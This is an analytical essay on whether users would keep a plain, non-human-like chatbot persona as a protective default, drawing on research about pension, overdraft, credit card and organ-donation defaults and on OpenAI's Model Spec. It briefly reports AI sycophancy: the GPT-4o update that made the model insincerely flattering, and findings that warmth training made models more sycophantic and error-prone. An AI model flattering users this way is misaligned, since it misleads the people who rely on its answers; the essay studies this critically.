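Unlike in a real change of default, participants in the experiment agreed to the switch for money and made it themselves, so they knew about the setting and how to change it back. A company that changed a default without telling anyone might keep more people on it. The participants were also paid survey-takers using computers. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) describe a similar experiment that includes iPhones and changes the default automatically, but they have yet to report results.

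### When the setting changes but the outcome doesn't

Even a default that lasts may not achieve its purpose. People who keep a setting through inattention may respond to it less than people who choose it, as researchers found with electricity pricing in Sacramento. They can also offset the default's effect in some other way.

British credit card holders can arrange to pay their bill automatically each month, and many choose to pay only the minimum, which leaves them in debt for years. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues tested a remedy on 40,708 people with new cards. For the treated half, they removed the minimum from the automatic payment options, leaving the full balance or a fixed sum of the cardholder's choice. Removing an option is a stronger intervention than changing a default, although people could still get much the same result by choosing a very small fixed sum.

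The change did not significantly reduce debt, although enrolment in automatic minimum payments fell from 36.9% to 9.6% and, after six months, the share of people paying exactly the minimum was seven percentage points lower. From the enrolment figures alone, the researchers would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5%.

Many cardholders had chosen fixed payments only slightly above the minimum. Others had not set up automatic payments and missed more bills. Those with higher automatic payments made fewer extra payments by hand. The best explanation is that cardholders had no spare money. Half of those whose bank records the researchers could see had run their accounts down to roughly zero at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card.

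A lonely user of a plain assistant could be in a similar position. The default changes how the assistant talks, but it doesn't give him anyone else to talk to. He might ask the assistant to play a friend, or download a companion app. A company that looked only at its settings data would still count him as protected.

Defaults can also make people less careful. *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) found that when British cardholders switched to automatic minimum payments, missed payments almost disappeared, but total repayments fell by about 40% because people stopped making the larger payments they had sometimes made before.

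Something similar may happen with organ donation. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, studied six places that switched to an opt-out system between 2000 and 2023: Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland. They compared changes in donor numbers there with those in 18 countries that kept an opt-in system.

The number of deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. Registered donors can end up not donating because all six places initially let families overrule presumed consent. The number of living donors, who typically give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. Surveys and experiments by Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that this is because people under an opt-out system are more likely to believe there are already enough organs.

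The fall in living donors is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 8.63 per million, and three of the six places switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants. But the evidence still shows that near-universal registration doesn't guarantee many more donations. It also suggests a risk for the plain default, because a parent who knows her son's chatbot is on the protective setting may stop asking what he talks to it about.

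### What makes a default last

The table lists the conditions that seem to help a default last and the facts about a chatbot that would show whether each condition is met. Attention and strength of preference probably matter most, given the results on search engines.

| A default lasts better when | What to check for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| People rarely think about the setting | Whether the assistant or app offers other styles, and how often |
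| They have only a weak preference for the alternative | How much users want a warm persona, especially when they are upset |
| It is the first version they use | Whether it applies to new accounts or replaces a persona people already know |
| They trust whoever set it | Whether users see it as sound advice or as the company protecting itself |
| Leaving is difficult or expensive | Whether switching takes one sentence, several menus or a guardian's approval |
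| The company wants them to stay on it | Whether warmth brings in more use or more subscriptions |

The company's interest can affect all the other conditions, because the company designs the menus, writes the prompts and describes each style. For example, when a US rule made some overdraft coverage opt-in, banks that earned fees from it had a financial incentive to persuade customers to sign up.

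## Would people keep a plain chatbot persona?

Most people would probably keep a plain persona for recipes, spreadsheets and other everyday questions, because few care enough about tone to change it. The persona would be much less likely to last in an emotional conversation, where a few words from the user can make the assistant warmer. The company that set the default might also abandon it before its users did.

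A pension default lasts partly because employees seldom see it, whereas a chatbot's persona is present in every reply. Seeing a default often doesn't necessarily make people change it. Many of the Americans who accepted money to try Bing were still using it two months later, though they saw it every time they searched. A bigger difference is that a chatbot's persona is easier to change. An employee has to fill in a form and a Bing user has to find a setting, but a chatbot user can type "talk to me like a friend", and may even change the assistant's manner without meaning to.

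### Defaults that give way in conversation

How easily a persona changes depends partly on the rules a developer trains its assistant to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and the higher level wins when two instructions conflict. A plain persona could sit at any of five levels:

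| Level | What can change the persona | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Context, without any request | The user jokes and uses slang, and the assistant starts to do the same |
| User | An explicit request | The user asks the assistant to talk like a friend |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from whoever builds the app | A company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model |
| System | OpenAI only | The user flips a switch in the settings, and OpenAI sends the model different instructions |
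| Root | Nothing short of a new Model Spec | No user can turn on the human-like style |

OpenAI gives an example in which a user's request for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, although the user never mentioned swearing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) classes tone and style as guidelines, but truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults that "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". So if a user writes to ChatGPT in a sad, chatty way, it may become warmer without being asked, but it shouldn't become less truthful. In practice, it is hard to change tone without affecting truthfulness, since models trained to be warm made more mistakes, especially with sad users.

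OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its style rules and kept most of the rest as defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI deleted passages on kindness and love of humanity as "style guidance", when they concern the model's character.

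A plain persona raises the same question of where style ends. Leaving out "happy to help!" is clearly a style choice, so under OpenAI's rules it should change with the user's mood. Not claiming to have missed the user since yesterday is arguably a matter of honesty, which should hold until the user explicitly asks for something else, such as a role-play. Some parts of a plain default could therefore last much longer than others.

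KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the model should not store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. This rule could greatly affect whether users keep a plain default. Suppose a user has one conversation a day, and each has a 1% chance of making the assistant warmer. If the change ends with the conversation, she gets the plain persona 99% of the time. If the change is permanent, the chance that she still has the plain persona after 90 days is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%.

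But the warm conversations in the remaining 1% would tend to be the ones in which a plain persona is supposed to protect people, because emotional disclosures were among the things that moved open models away from their usual character in experiments by Lu and colleagues. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so some changes of tone will happen even where its rules forbid them.

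### A switch that users can't talk their way past

If the persona is a guideline or a user-level default, users can bypass a warning at the settings switch by asking for the warm style in conversation. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to put the plain persona at the system level. ChatGPT would then decline requests to act like a friend and direct users to the settings, where they would see the warning.

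OpenAI generally puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level, to give users more control and "avoid being paternalistic". A lonely adult who asked for warmth and was sent to a settings menu might well find that paternalistic or cold.

The company does make exceptions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a root-level section, added to the Model Spec in October 2025, that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. On paper, then, an adult could ask ChatGPT for a friendlier tone but not for a companion that discourages her from seeing her friends. The teenage version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, is also not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*).

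These exceptions suggest a compromise in which adults can change the assistant's tone by asking, but it never promises lifelong loyalty, even if asked. This would keep more of the protection than a plain default that users can turn off entirely, and would annoy fewer people than one they can't change. It would also depend much less on the warning.

### Style settings

People who want a lasting change can use ChatGPT's personalisation menu. By January 2026 it offered base styles such as Friendly, and separate controls for traits such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. A user can ask for fewer emojis and still keep a conversational tone. But like the presets, these controls change only the assistant's manner, so an assistant set to be less warm may still flatter users or claim to have feelings.

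A company couldn't measure how many people had left a plain default just by counting changes to this menu. Someone who asks for a friendlier tone at the start of every conversation has left the default in practice, though her settings still show the plain persona. Someone who chooses Friendly out of curiosity but then uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets has hardly left it.

Existing users' history could also undo a plain default. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* explains that earlier conversations can carry over to a new model, including preferences the user has shared. If someone has spent a year telling ChatGPT that she enjoys banter, a newly plain model might go back to bantering with her almost at once. A company could prevent this by ignoring old preferences about tone, but its users would probably feel that the assistant had forgotten them.

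### Does choosing a persona make people trust it more?

With an opt-in switch, people choose the human-like persona rather than getting it by default, and choosing it might itself raise their trust. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of control with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Before a conversation, users set eight aspects of its personality, such as vibrancy, decency and subservience, on five-point sliders. They could then move one slider at each turn.

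Sixty people used the chatbot to talk through a stressful deadline, a nightmare, and a team project with an idle colleague. They valued the control, reported greater trust and saw the chatbot as more human-like. If an opt-in persona had the same effect, people who turned it on might trust it more than they would an identical default persona.

The study is weak evidence for that because all sixty participants could move the sliders. Without a comparison group whose chatbot had a fixed personality, the study cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of spending time with a chatbot that follows instructions. Someone who enjoys adjusting a chatbot and says she trusts it might still check its answers.

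People's preferences for the chatbot depended on the task, and while some left its personality fairly steady, others kept adjusting it. A plain persona that suits someone planning a project may not suit her after a nightmare. She could keep the default for most of the week and drop it on a bad night, so asking whether she would keep it may be the wrong question.

### What happened to GPT-4o

The best natural evidence about demand for a warm persona comes from GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had grown attached to. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) says some of these users had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

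On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and two weeks later it did. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day.

The 0.1% figure is a share of all users, including free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure therefore can't show that almost nobody wants a warm assistant enough to choose one, so it can't be used as evidence for a plain default.

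OpenAI had also used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added the style controls. By January 2026, someone who had liked GPT-4o for its warmth could get a warm and more capable model by default. The people still choosing GPT-4o wanted that particular model enough to give up a more capable one. Far more people might leave a plain default for an equally capable warm assistant.

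The figure may overstate the demand for warmth in one respect, since some people kept GPT-4o for creative writing or because they had built a routine around it. But this correction is probably small compared with the others.

Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and 0.1% of that is 500,000. The exact number who chose GPT-4o depends on how many people were using ChatGPT by January and whether OpenAI based its percentage on daily or weekly users. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000 of those 500 million weekly users. Some of them may have been among GPT-4o's last users, but neither figure shows how many.

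When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it left the model available through its API, the service other companies use to build on its models. A devoted user could therefore have looked for an app that still ran GPT-4o. People who dislike a plain default in one product could likewise look for a different product.

A company with this many users could test this directly and fairly easily. It could randomly give new accounts either a plain or a warm persona, offer both groups the same style menu, and record changes of setting and requests for a different tone over several months. That would show how many people switch away from each default, and whether they do so on their first day of use or later, when they first have a bad day.

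### The company moves the default

The GPT-4o episode is better evidence about companies than about users. A fairly small group complained, and OpenAI responded by making the standard models warmer for everyone. A company could likewise change a plain default even if most users were content to leave it alone.

A chatbot's default personality can change quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and announced four days later that it had withdrawn the update because the model had become too agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company explains that it had been trying to make the default personality feel more intuitive. It trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and gave too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the model's support insincere.

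No user had chosen this personality. OpenAI concluded that one default could not suit 500 million people a week, and promised a choice of several. But more choice does little for users who never change the default, because they get whatever the company's latest round of training produces. A plain assistant tuned on the same kind of feedback might gradually become a flattering one without anybody deciding to change it. The danger is flattery more than friendliness, since people comparing answers in the *HumT DumT* datasets slightly preferred the less human-like ones.

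An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different model behaviours, and that the company can train and test them independently. That may be true of a company that checks for both. But when Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models for warmth alone, the models also became more sycophantic.

The default has kept moving since then, as OpenAI's release notes record:

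| Date | Change to ChatGPT's standard model |
|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational and adapts its tone more to context |
| 10 February 2026 | Its tone becomes more measured and grounded |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more natural in everyday conversation |

OpenAI made the January change by rewriting the system prompt. It could presumably introduce a plainer default just as easily, and reverse it a few weeks later. If a regulator or outside researcher had tested the persona in January, their findings would have been out of date by mid-February. Dropping most of the style rules from the Model Spec makes such changes harder for outsiders to judge, because they have fewer written rules for comparison.

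### Does warmth pay?

Critics often assume that companies make chatbots warm because warmth keeps people using them. Elgan argues that the teenage version of ChatGPT shows OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful, and that the company also knows the harms are profitable. The teenage version supports the first claim but not the second, because a company can have other reasons to treat adults differently, including the complaints it gets when it restricts them.

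Experiments give the commercial argument only modest support. People sent more messages to a human-like chatbot in short chats, but the engaging voice Fang and colleagues tested barely lengthened daily use, and the relationship-seeking models Kirk and colleagues tested lost much of their appeal within a month. All the participants were paid, so the results are weak evidence about whether a warm persona keeps customers subscribing.

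OpenAI's changes also haven't consistently favoured engagement. The company cut teasers, which presumably keep people chatting. In the Model Spec, it commits to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the February and March changes are at least consistent with it.

Complaints from paying customers may put more pressure on a company to drop a plain persona than any calculation about engagement. People who miss a warm persona know what they have lost, and some will cancel or sign a petition. Most people whom a plain persona has protected from a bad decision or an unhealthy attachment will never know it, so they have no reason to write in. Even a company that listens carefully to its users could therefore hear mainly from those who want the warm persona back.

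Competition could also push companies away from a plain default. Because a developer's instructions outrank a user's, any company building on OpenAI's models can give its app a warm persona, whatever persona ChatGPT has. OpenAI says it gives developers this freedom partly because it trusts competition to hurt those who restrict their users too much. If users experience a plain persona as a restriction, competition would hurt companies that use one too. A company would risk more by adopting a plain default alone than by adopting it along with the rest of the industry.

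### The adult mode that didn't arrive

In October 2025 Altman promised that ChatGPT would act like a friend only for those who wanted it. He was also preparing a less restricted version for adults. In January 2026 OpenAI said it was still making progress on the adult version and had introduced age prediction in most markets to identify younger users. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that by September, after repeated delays, the project had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content.

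OpenAI held back erotica until it could tell adults from children, but it released the friendlier style without that check. It treated warmth as an ordinary preference that users could choose from a menu, and it made the standard persona warmer too. Advocates of a plain default want companies to handle emotional closeness with some of the caution they apply to sexual content.

The delay should also concern those advocates. If a company put the human-like persona behind a similar age check, adults might wait a year or more for the option that was supposed to make a plain default acceptable. Until then, those who wanted a friend could ask the chatbot to act like one if the rules allowed it, or otherwise find another app.

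## Who leaves a protective default?

Which users leave a plain default matters more than how many do. If only one user in ten turned on the human-like style, but that tenth included most of the people prone to emotional dependence, the default would mainly protect people who didn't need it.

Research on household finances suggests that people with less money or knowledge tend to keep whatever default they get, which helps them if the default is good. But it also suggests that when a default restricts a risky product, the people who have had the most trouble with that product can be the most likely to turn the product back on. Either pattern could occur with a plain default persona, and the little evidence about chatbots weakly supports the second pattern.

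### People who keep what they get

In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) asked 825 people to make five financial decisions, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. In each decision, one option would save the most money. The form randomly preselected that option, a worse one or none.

People chose the best option 78% of the time when it was the default, 71% when there was no default and 62% when the default was a worse option. The effect was more than twice as large among participants in the lower half by socioeconomic status (a mix of income, education and occupation) as among those in the upper half. It was also larger among people who knew less about finance or scored lower on a numeracy test. On average, participants expected the default to make almost no difference, guessing that they would be right 65% of the time with a good default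 and 64% with a bad one.

A good default therefore narrowed the gap between richer and poorer participants, and a bad one widened it. In a survey of American employees whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a pension, just under half said they had kept the default contribution, and about the same share had kept the default investments. Again, people with lower status or less financial experience were more likely to keep both. Mrkva and colleagues don't conclude that keeping the defaults helped them, because the usual default contributions are too low for many people.

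Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than status. In the experiment on financial decisions, the difference by status almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for financial knowledge and numeracy. In another experiment, about precautions against COVID-19, people who struggled with health statistics followed the default more, but financial knowledge made no significant difference. In a third, which included business students, status had no effect but financial knowledge still did. The researchers suggest that people who know little about a subject feel anxious and unsure when deciding, so they rely on the default.

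For a persona, the relevant knowledge is probably about chatbots, such as knowing that an assistant can write "I missed you" without having missed anyone. If the pattern carries over, the people who understand this least will be the most likely to keep the default persona. This supports a plain default and argues even more strongly against a warm one, because the people most likely to mistake the assistant for a friend would be the least likely to switch off the warm persona.

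This pattern may not carry over to choosing an assistant's persona, because most of these experiments used questions with right answers that took some working out. Choosing between a friendly voice and a plain one doesn't require calculation, and someone who has never heard of a language model may still know which she likes. However, the first experiment also included three choices with no right answer, about flight insurance, a laptop and a painkiller, and people with lower status kept the default more often there too.

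### The overdraft rule

The second pattern is clearest in a US banking rule from 2010. An overdraft happens when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference. Before the rule, most American banks allowed overdrafts on debit card purchases and cash withdrawals without asking customers, and charged a fee each time.

The fees were high for such small loans. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, gives a typical debit card overdraft in 2006 as $20 and a typical fee as $27. If the customer repaid the money after a week, the annual interest rate was:

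(27 / 20) × (365 / 7) × 100 ≈ 7,039%

At the banks in one official study, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year incurred more than 90% of the overdraft fees. People on low incomes and people from minorities were overrepresented in this group.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded with a default. From the summer of 2010, a bank could charge for these overdrafts only if the customer had opted in. For everyone else, banks would usually decline the card, at no charge. Regulators cited the success of automatic pension enrolment. To stop banks from getting round the rule, they required a separate notice of the fees before a customer could consent, and consent had to be a deliberate act, such as ticking a box or telling a member of staff. Banks had to offer the same account terms to customers who refused as to those who agreed, and those who agreed could change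 their minds. The rule left out cheques and regular bills because people said they wanted banks to cover those.

People seemed likely to be happy to keep this default. In a 2012 survey cited by Willis, more than three-quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card declined than pay a $35 fee.

Yet those who had overdrawn most were the most likely to opt in. One large bank reported these figures in November 2010, a few months after the rule began:

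| Overdrafts per year before the rule | Customers who opted in |
|---|---|
| Fewer than four | 21% |
| Four to nine | 41% |
| Ten or more | 53% |

Later data from several large banks show the same pattern, with lower opt-in rates. Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017) analyzed data from 2011 and 2012 in *Data Point*, a report from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that took over the rule. They found that 30.5% of frequent overdrafters (accounts with more than ten overdrafts or returned payments in a year) had opted in, compared with 12.2% of other account holders.

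### What opting in cost

Customers who opted in paid an average of $21.61 a month in fees for overdrafts and returned payments, compared with $2.98 for everyone else, according to an earlier CFPB report (Bakker, Kelly and colleagues, 2014, *Data Point*). Bakker and colleagues warn that this gap doesn't show the effect of opting in. Customers who overdraw a lot would pay more in any case, so some of the gap comes from sorting, meaning a difference in who ends up in each setting.

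Low and colleagues better isolated the effect of the setting by comparing frequent overdrafters who had opted in with those who hadn't. The two groups had similar median credit scores (571 and 573) and median balances ($312 and $304). The median customer who had opted in overdrew 22 times a year and paid 19 fees, one of which was refunded. The median customer in the other group overdrew 18 times and paid five fees. At $34 a fee, the difference of 13 fees after the refund came to $442 a year.

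Customers who have not opted in can still overdraw their accounts with a debit card. A customer can buy groceries while there is enough money in the account, and then a cheque can clear before the grocery payment does, leaving too little to cover it. The bank has already approved the purchase, so it must let the payment through, but it can charge a fee only if the customer has opted in. The median frequent overdrafter had about a dozen debit card overdrafts a year in both groups, but only the customers who had opted in paid fees, on nearly all of their overdrafts.

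The CFPB found that heavy overdrafters who did not opt in cut their fees by more than $450 on average in the second half of 2010, according to Lake County News' *Report raises concerns about impact of overdraft practices on consumers*.

### Did the default fail?

Willis argues that the overdraft default failed dramatically because frequent overdrafters, the people it was mainly meant for, left it at the highest rate. Fees per overdraft also rose after the rule, and by one estimate banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%. But that total includes fees on cheques, which the rule did not cover.

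Low and colleagues' figures support a more favorable view of the default. If 30.5% of frequent overdrafters had opted in, nearly 70% still had the default and avoided most of the card fees. People at risk can be heavily over-represented among those who leave a default even when most of them stay.

Some simple algebra shows how. Let v be the share of people at risk, a the share of them who opt in, and b the share of everyone else who does. The at-risk share of those who opt in is then:

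v × a / (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

In Low and colleagues' data, frequent overdrafters held 9.1% of accounts. Of their accounts, 30.5% had opted in, compared with 12.2% of other accounts, so frequent overdrafters held 20% of the accounts that had opted in and 7% of those that had not.

The same calculation shows how a survey could mislead a chatbot company, because the people at serious risk are probably a much smaller group. Suppose one user in a hundred is prone to emotional dependence, and 60% of those users turn on the human-like style, compared with 20% of everyone else. The at-risk users would make up only about 3% of the people using that style. A company that surveyed everyone using it would find that nearly all of them were fine, even though most at-risk users had turned it on.

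### Wanting the product or getting talked into it

Some frequent overdrafters probably left the default because they badly wanted overdrafts. A person who often runs out of money may want to be able to buy petrol in an emergency. But Willis shows that banks also worked hard to get these customers to leave.

Banks concentrated on the customers who paid the most fees. They phoned them at home and approached them in branches, and at least one bank paid its staff a bonus for signing them up. Some adverts described the change as a loss, with lines such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Some banks made online customers click yes or no before they could reach their accounts. New customers often had to tick one of two boxes, so the default had almost disappeared. By 2012, more than half of new accounts at some large banks were opted in, although only 15% of all accounts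 at the banks in a CFPB study were opted in by the end of 2010.

Many customers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. In surveys that Willis cites, 60% of those who said they had opted in did so partly to avoid a nonexistent fee for declined cards. Nearly two-thirds wanted to avoid bouncing cheques, which the rule didn't affect. Almost half wanted the marketing to stop. More than half of people who had paid a card overdraft fee in the previous year didn't believe they had opted in.

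The differences between banks also suggest that persuasion mattered. According to the CFPB, more than 40% of new customers opted in at some banks in 2011, while the figure at others was in single digits. The banks were all subject to the same law, and their customers' wishes are unlikely to have differed that much.

Many frequent overdrafters left the default. Mrkva and colleagues' results might lead one to expect the opposite, since frequent overdrafters tend to have low credit scores and little spare money. Low and colleagues' breakdown of frequent overdrafters into six groups, based on their finances and habits, suggests why many left. The group that overdrew most often, with a median of 43 overdrafts or returned payments a year, had the highest opt-in rate, at 38%. The group with the largest deposits came next, at 33%. The group with the smallest deposits, mostly young people with no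 credit score, had one of the two lowest rates, at 24.5%.

These differences are modest, and Low and colleagues describe the rates as similar. Opting in may also have slightly increased the number of overdrafts. But leaving the default was more closely associated with heavy use of the product than with poverty. If chatbots are similar, a user who knows little about AI and has plenty of company might keep a plain persona for years, while someone who talks to an assistant every night might leave it regardless of how much they know about AI.

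### Four conditions for failure

Willis concludes from the overdraft case and others that a protective default is likely to fail under four conditions: a company opposes it, the company can reach people while they are deciding, people find the choice confusing, and they aren't sure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty normally help a default, because people who don't know what to do tend to do nothing. But they also make people easier to persuade, so they weaken a default when someone is trying to undermine it.

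How strongly a chatbot company would oppose a plain default may depend on how much it earns from human-likeness. Banks earned an estimated $20 billion in 2009 from the fees the rule was meant to restrict, whereas trials have found only modest signs that warmth makes people use an assistant more. A company that chose a plain default voluntarily might have little reason to oppose it. A companion app company would have much more reason, because it sells human-likeness.

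A company's opposition to a protective default also depends on how much it can gain when people switch. Another US rule required credit card companies to get customers' consent before charging over-limit fees. It resembled the overdraft rule, but the law also capped the fees, and most card companies decided that persuading customers to opt in wasn't worth the trouble. A similar approach to chatbots would restrict the human-like setting as well as making it opt-in. For example, the rules might forbid an assistant in that setting from promising lifelong loyalty, or a company from charging extra for affection. The company would then gain less by moving people into the setting, and the people who moved would face less risk.

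Access is the condition that chatbots meet most clearly. A bank had to write to its customers, phone them or catch them at a cash machine. An assistant is already in conversation with its users, sometimes when they are most upset, and can offer to change its style during that conversation. Makers of companion apps could also advertise to users of plain assistants, as fund companies did when Sweden gave citizens a low-cost default fund for part of their pensions. The fund companies had no role in the process, which the government ran, but they advertised heavily, and those with the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people out of the default.

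Choosing a persona is less confusing than choosing overdraft coverage, which banks sold under names such as "Courtesy Pay" and "Bounce Protection", because anyone can try two styles and notice the difference in a minute. The consequences are harder to see. Users would not learn from a label like "Friendly" that training for warmth can make a model less accurate. They might also assume that a plain assistant is less capable, much as bank customers assumed that refusing card overdrafts meant bounced cheques, and a company could encourage this by calling the plain setting "Basic". Overdrawn customers eventually saw the fee on a statement, but users get no similar record of the evenings they have spent with a chatbot instead of a friend.

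Preferences probably vary most. Someone who uses an assistant for spreadsheets may hardly care about its tone, so a default or a well-timed offer could determine which persona they use. People who know what they want are harder to influence. Willis describes an experiment in which a default put part of low-income Americans' tax refunds into savings. It made no difference, probably because they had already planned how to spend the money. Users who stayed with GPT-4o to the end probably felt as strongly about its manner, and would turn on a warm persona without being persuaded. A ban on in-chat offers would therefore help keep undecided users on the plain setting, but would do little to stop the people who most want a companion from leaving it.

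### What adolescents and their parents preferred

The most direct evidence about who wants a human-like chatbot comes from a study by Kim and colleagues, which Americans for Responsible Innovation used as the model for its demonstration. The study recruited 284 pairs in the United States, each an adolescent aged 11 to 15 and a parent. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates.

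The relational chatbot's replies included "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime". The plain chatbot, which Kim and colleagues call transparent, acknowledged that being ignored can be upsetting but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The conversations were almost the same length, and both chatbots encouraged the student to talk to the group.

On five-point scales, adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.03 compared with 3.30) and emotionally closer (3.62 compared with 2.83). They also trusted it more (3.95 compared with 3.64), but Kim and colleagues do not list trust among the differences that held up in further checks. The difference in helpfulness (4.29 compared with 3.88) was not statistically significant.

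When adolescents were asked which chatbot they would prefer to use, 66.8% chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the plain one and 19.4% liked both equally. These figures exclude 31 adolescents who wanted neither or weren't sure. Including them lowers the share who chose the relational chatbot to about 60%.

Those who chose it differed in several ways from those who chose the plain style. The table gives their scores on standard questionnaires, where 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation.

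| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred plain |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (reported by the adolescent) | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Stress (reported by the adolescent) | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Quality of family relationships (reported by the parent) | 46.6 | 51.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups, and social isolation did not differ significantly in pairwise comparisons. The isolation result is surprising if lonely adolescents are most drawn to a relational chatbot. Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both styles, but not significantly poorer than those who preferred the plain style.

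Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style can be especially appealing to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, but a milder reading fits the scores better. The adolescents who preferred that style had an anxiety score of 51.3, which is close to average, as one would expect of two-thirds of the sample. The 35 or so who preferred the plain chatbot were the unusual group, and were less anxious than most. Preference accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety, so a company couldn't identify anxious teenagers by their choice of style.

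The study also didn't test a real opt-in. The adolescents read about another student's problem and never talked to either chatbot. They only had to say which one they would prefer, whereas leaving a default means finding a setting or asking a parent. Nobody started with a default, so the study can't show how many would have kept one. Some of those who preferred the relational style would surely have kept a plain assistant if they had started with one, especially since they didn't find it significantly less helpful.

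The plain chatbot may also have been poorly written. It referred to itself in the third person and cited research to a student who felt left out. A better-written plain persona that said "That sounds like a rotten day" without claiming to share the feeling might have attracted more than 14%.

### The parents who would hold the switch

The proposal for minors lets a guardian control the switch, on the assumption that parents will be more cautious than their children. In Kim and colleagues' study, parents were more cautious, but not by much. The plain style was chosen by 28.8% of parents, about twice the rate among adolescents, but 53.4% of parents chose the relational style. That share falls to about half if parents who wanted neither style or weren't sure are included.

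It isn't entirely clear whether the parents were choosing a chatbot for their child or for themselves, because the paper describes the question both ways. If they were choosing for their child, about half of them might see little reason to keep the plain setting. If they were choosing for themselves, they might be stricter about what a 12-year-old uses. These parents were also unusually familiar with the technology, since 52% had used a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI. Parents who have never tried one may be warier.

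A default could still influence parents who only mildly prefer the relational style, because many would take a plain setting for children as advice. That advice would be weaker if the company described the relational setting as more supportive in its parental controls. Parents could also be persuaded in the way bank customers were, and much of the persuasion would come from their children.

If a guardian controls the switch, the preferences of parents whose adolescents are at greatest risk matter most. The comparison between all the adolescents and all the parents doesn't show what those parents preferred. Poor family relationships, one of the traits associated with a preference for the relational style, could make a guardian's control less reliable. A parent who barely speaks to her son may not know what he uses a chatbot for, or may be relieved that he is talking to something, but she could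 equally be stricter than most parents.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Adults who turn to AI companions for social connection also often have smaller social networks and lower wellbeing, according to research cited by Kim and colleagues. In another study they cite, adolescents and young adults who had supportive conversations with chatbots reported more loneliness and less support from other people than those who didn't.

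One explanation is that people use technology to make up for a lack of company. Kim and colleagues cite social media research in which loneliness predicted more use of social networks, and young adults who wanted to compensate for loneliness had more online-only friends.

Loneliness can also follow chatbot use, as it did in the French and American trials, and a year-long survey found links in both directions. Loneliness probably leads some people to chatbots, and heavy use then makes some of them lonelier. No trial has shown that this happens more with a human-like style than with a plain one, so we don't know how much turning the style on adds to a lonely person's risk.

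If lonely people are the ones who opt in, a company could wrongly dismiss real harm from the human-like style by saying that its users were already lonely. Asking people about their loneliness before they opt in would only partly settle the matter, because loneliness changes. Someone who was content at sign-up and kept the plain persona for a year may turn on the warm one the week after her divorce.

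## Does a warning at the switch help people choose?

If a company can't tell which users are at risk, it could warn everyone when they turn on the human-like style. Such a warning would probably do little for the people who need it most. In most experiments, warnings changed people's opinions more than their behavior, and vulnerable people were no more likely than others to stay away. British banks had better results with text messages that reached customers while they could still avoid a charge.

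### Informing people or sorting them

A warning that informs people should help them understand the setting better, deter high-risk users at least as much as others, and reduce the number of people who later regret turning the style on. A warning that only sorts people deters cautious users who were at little risk, while high-risk users turn the style on as they would have without it.

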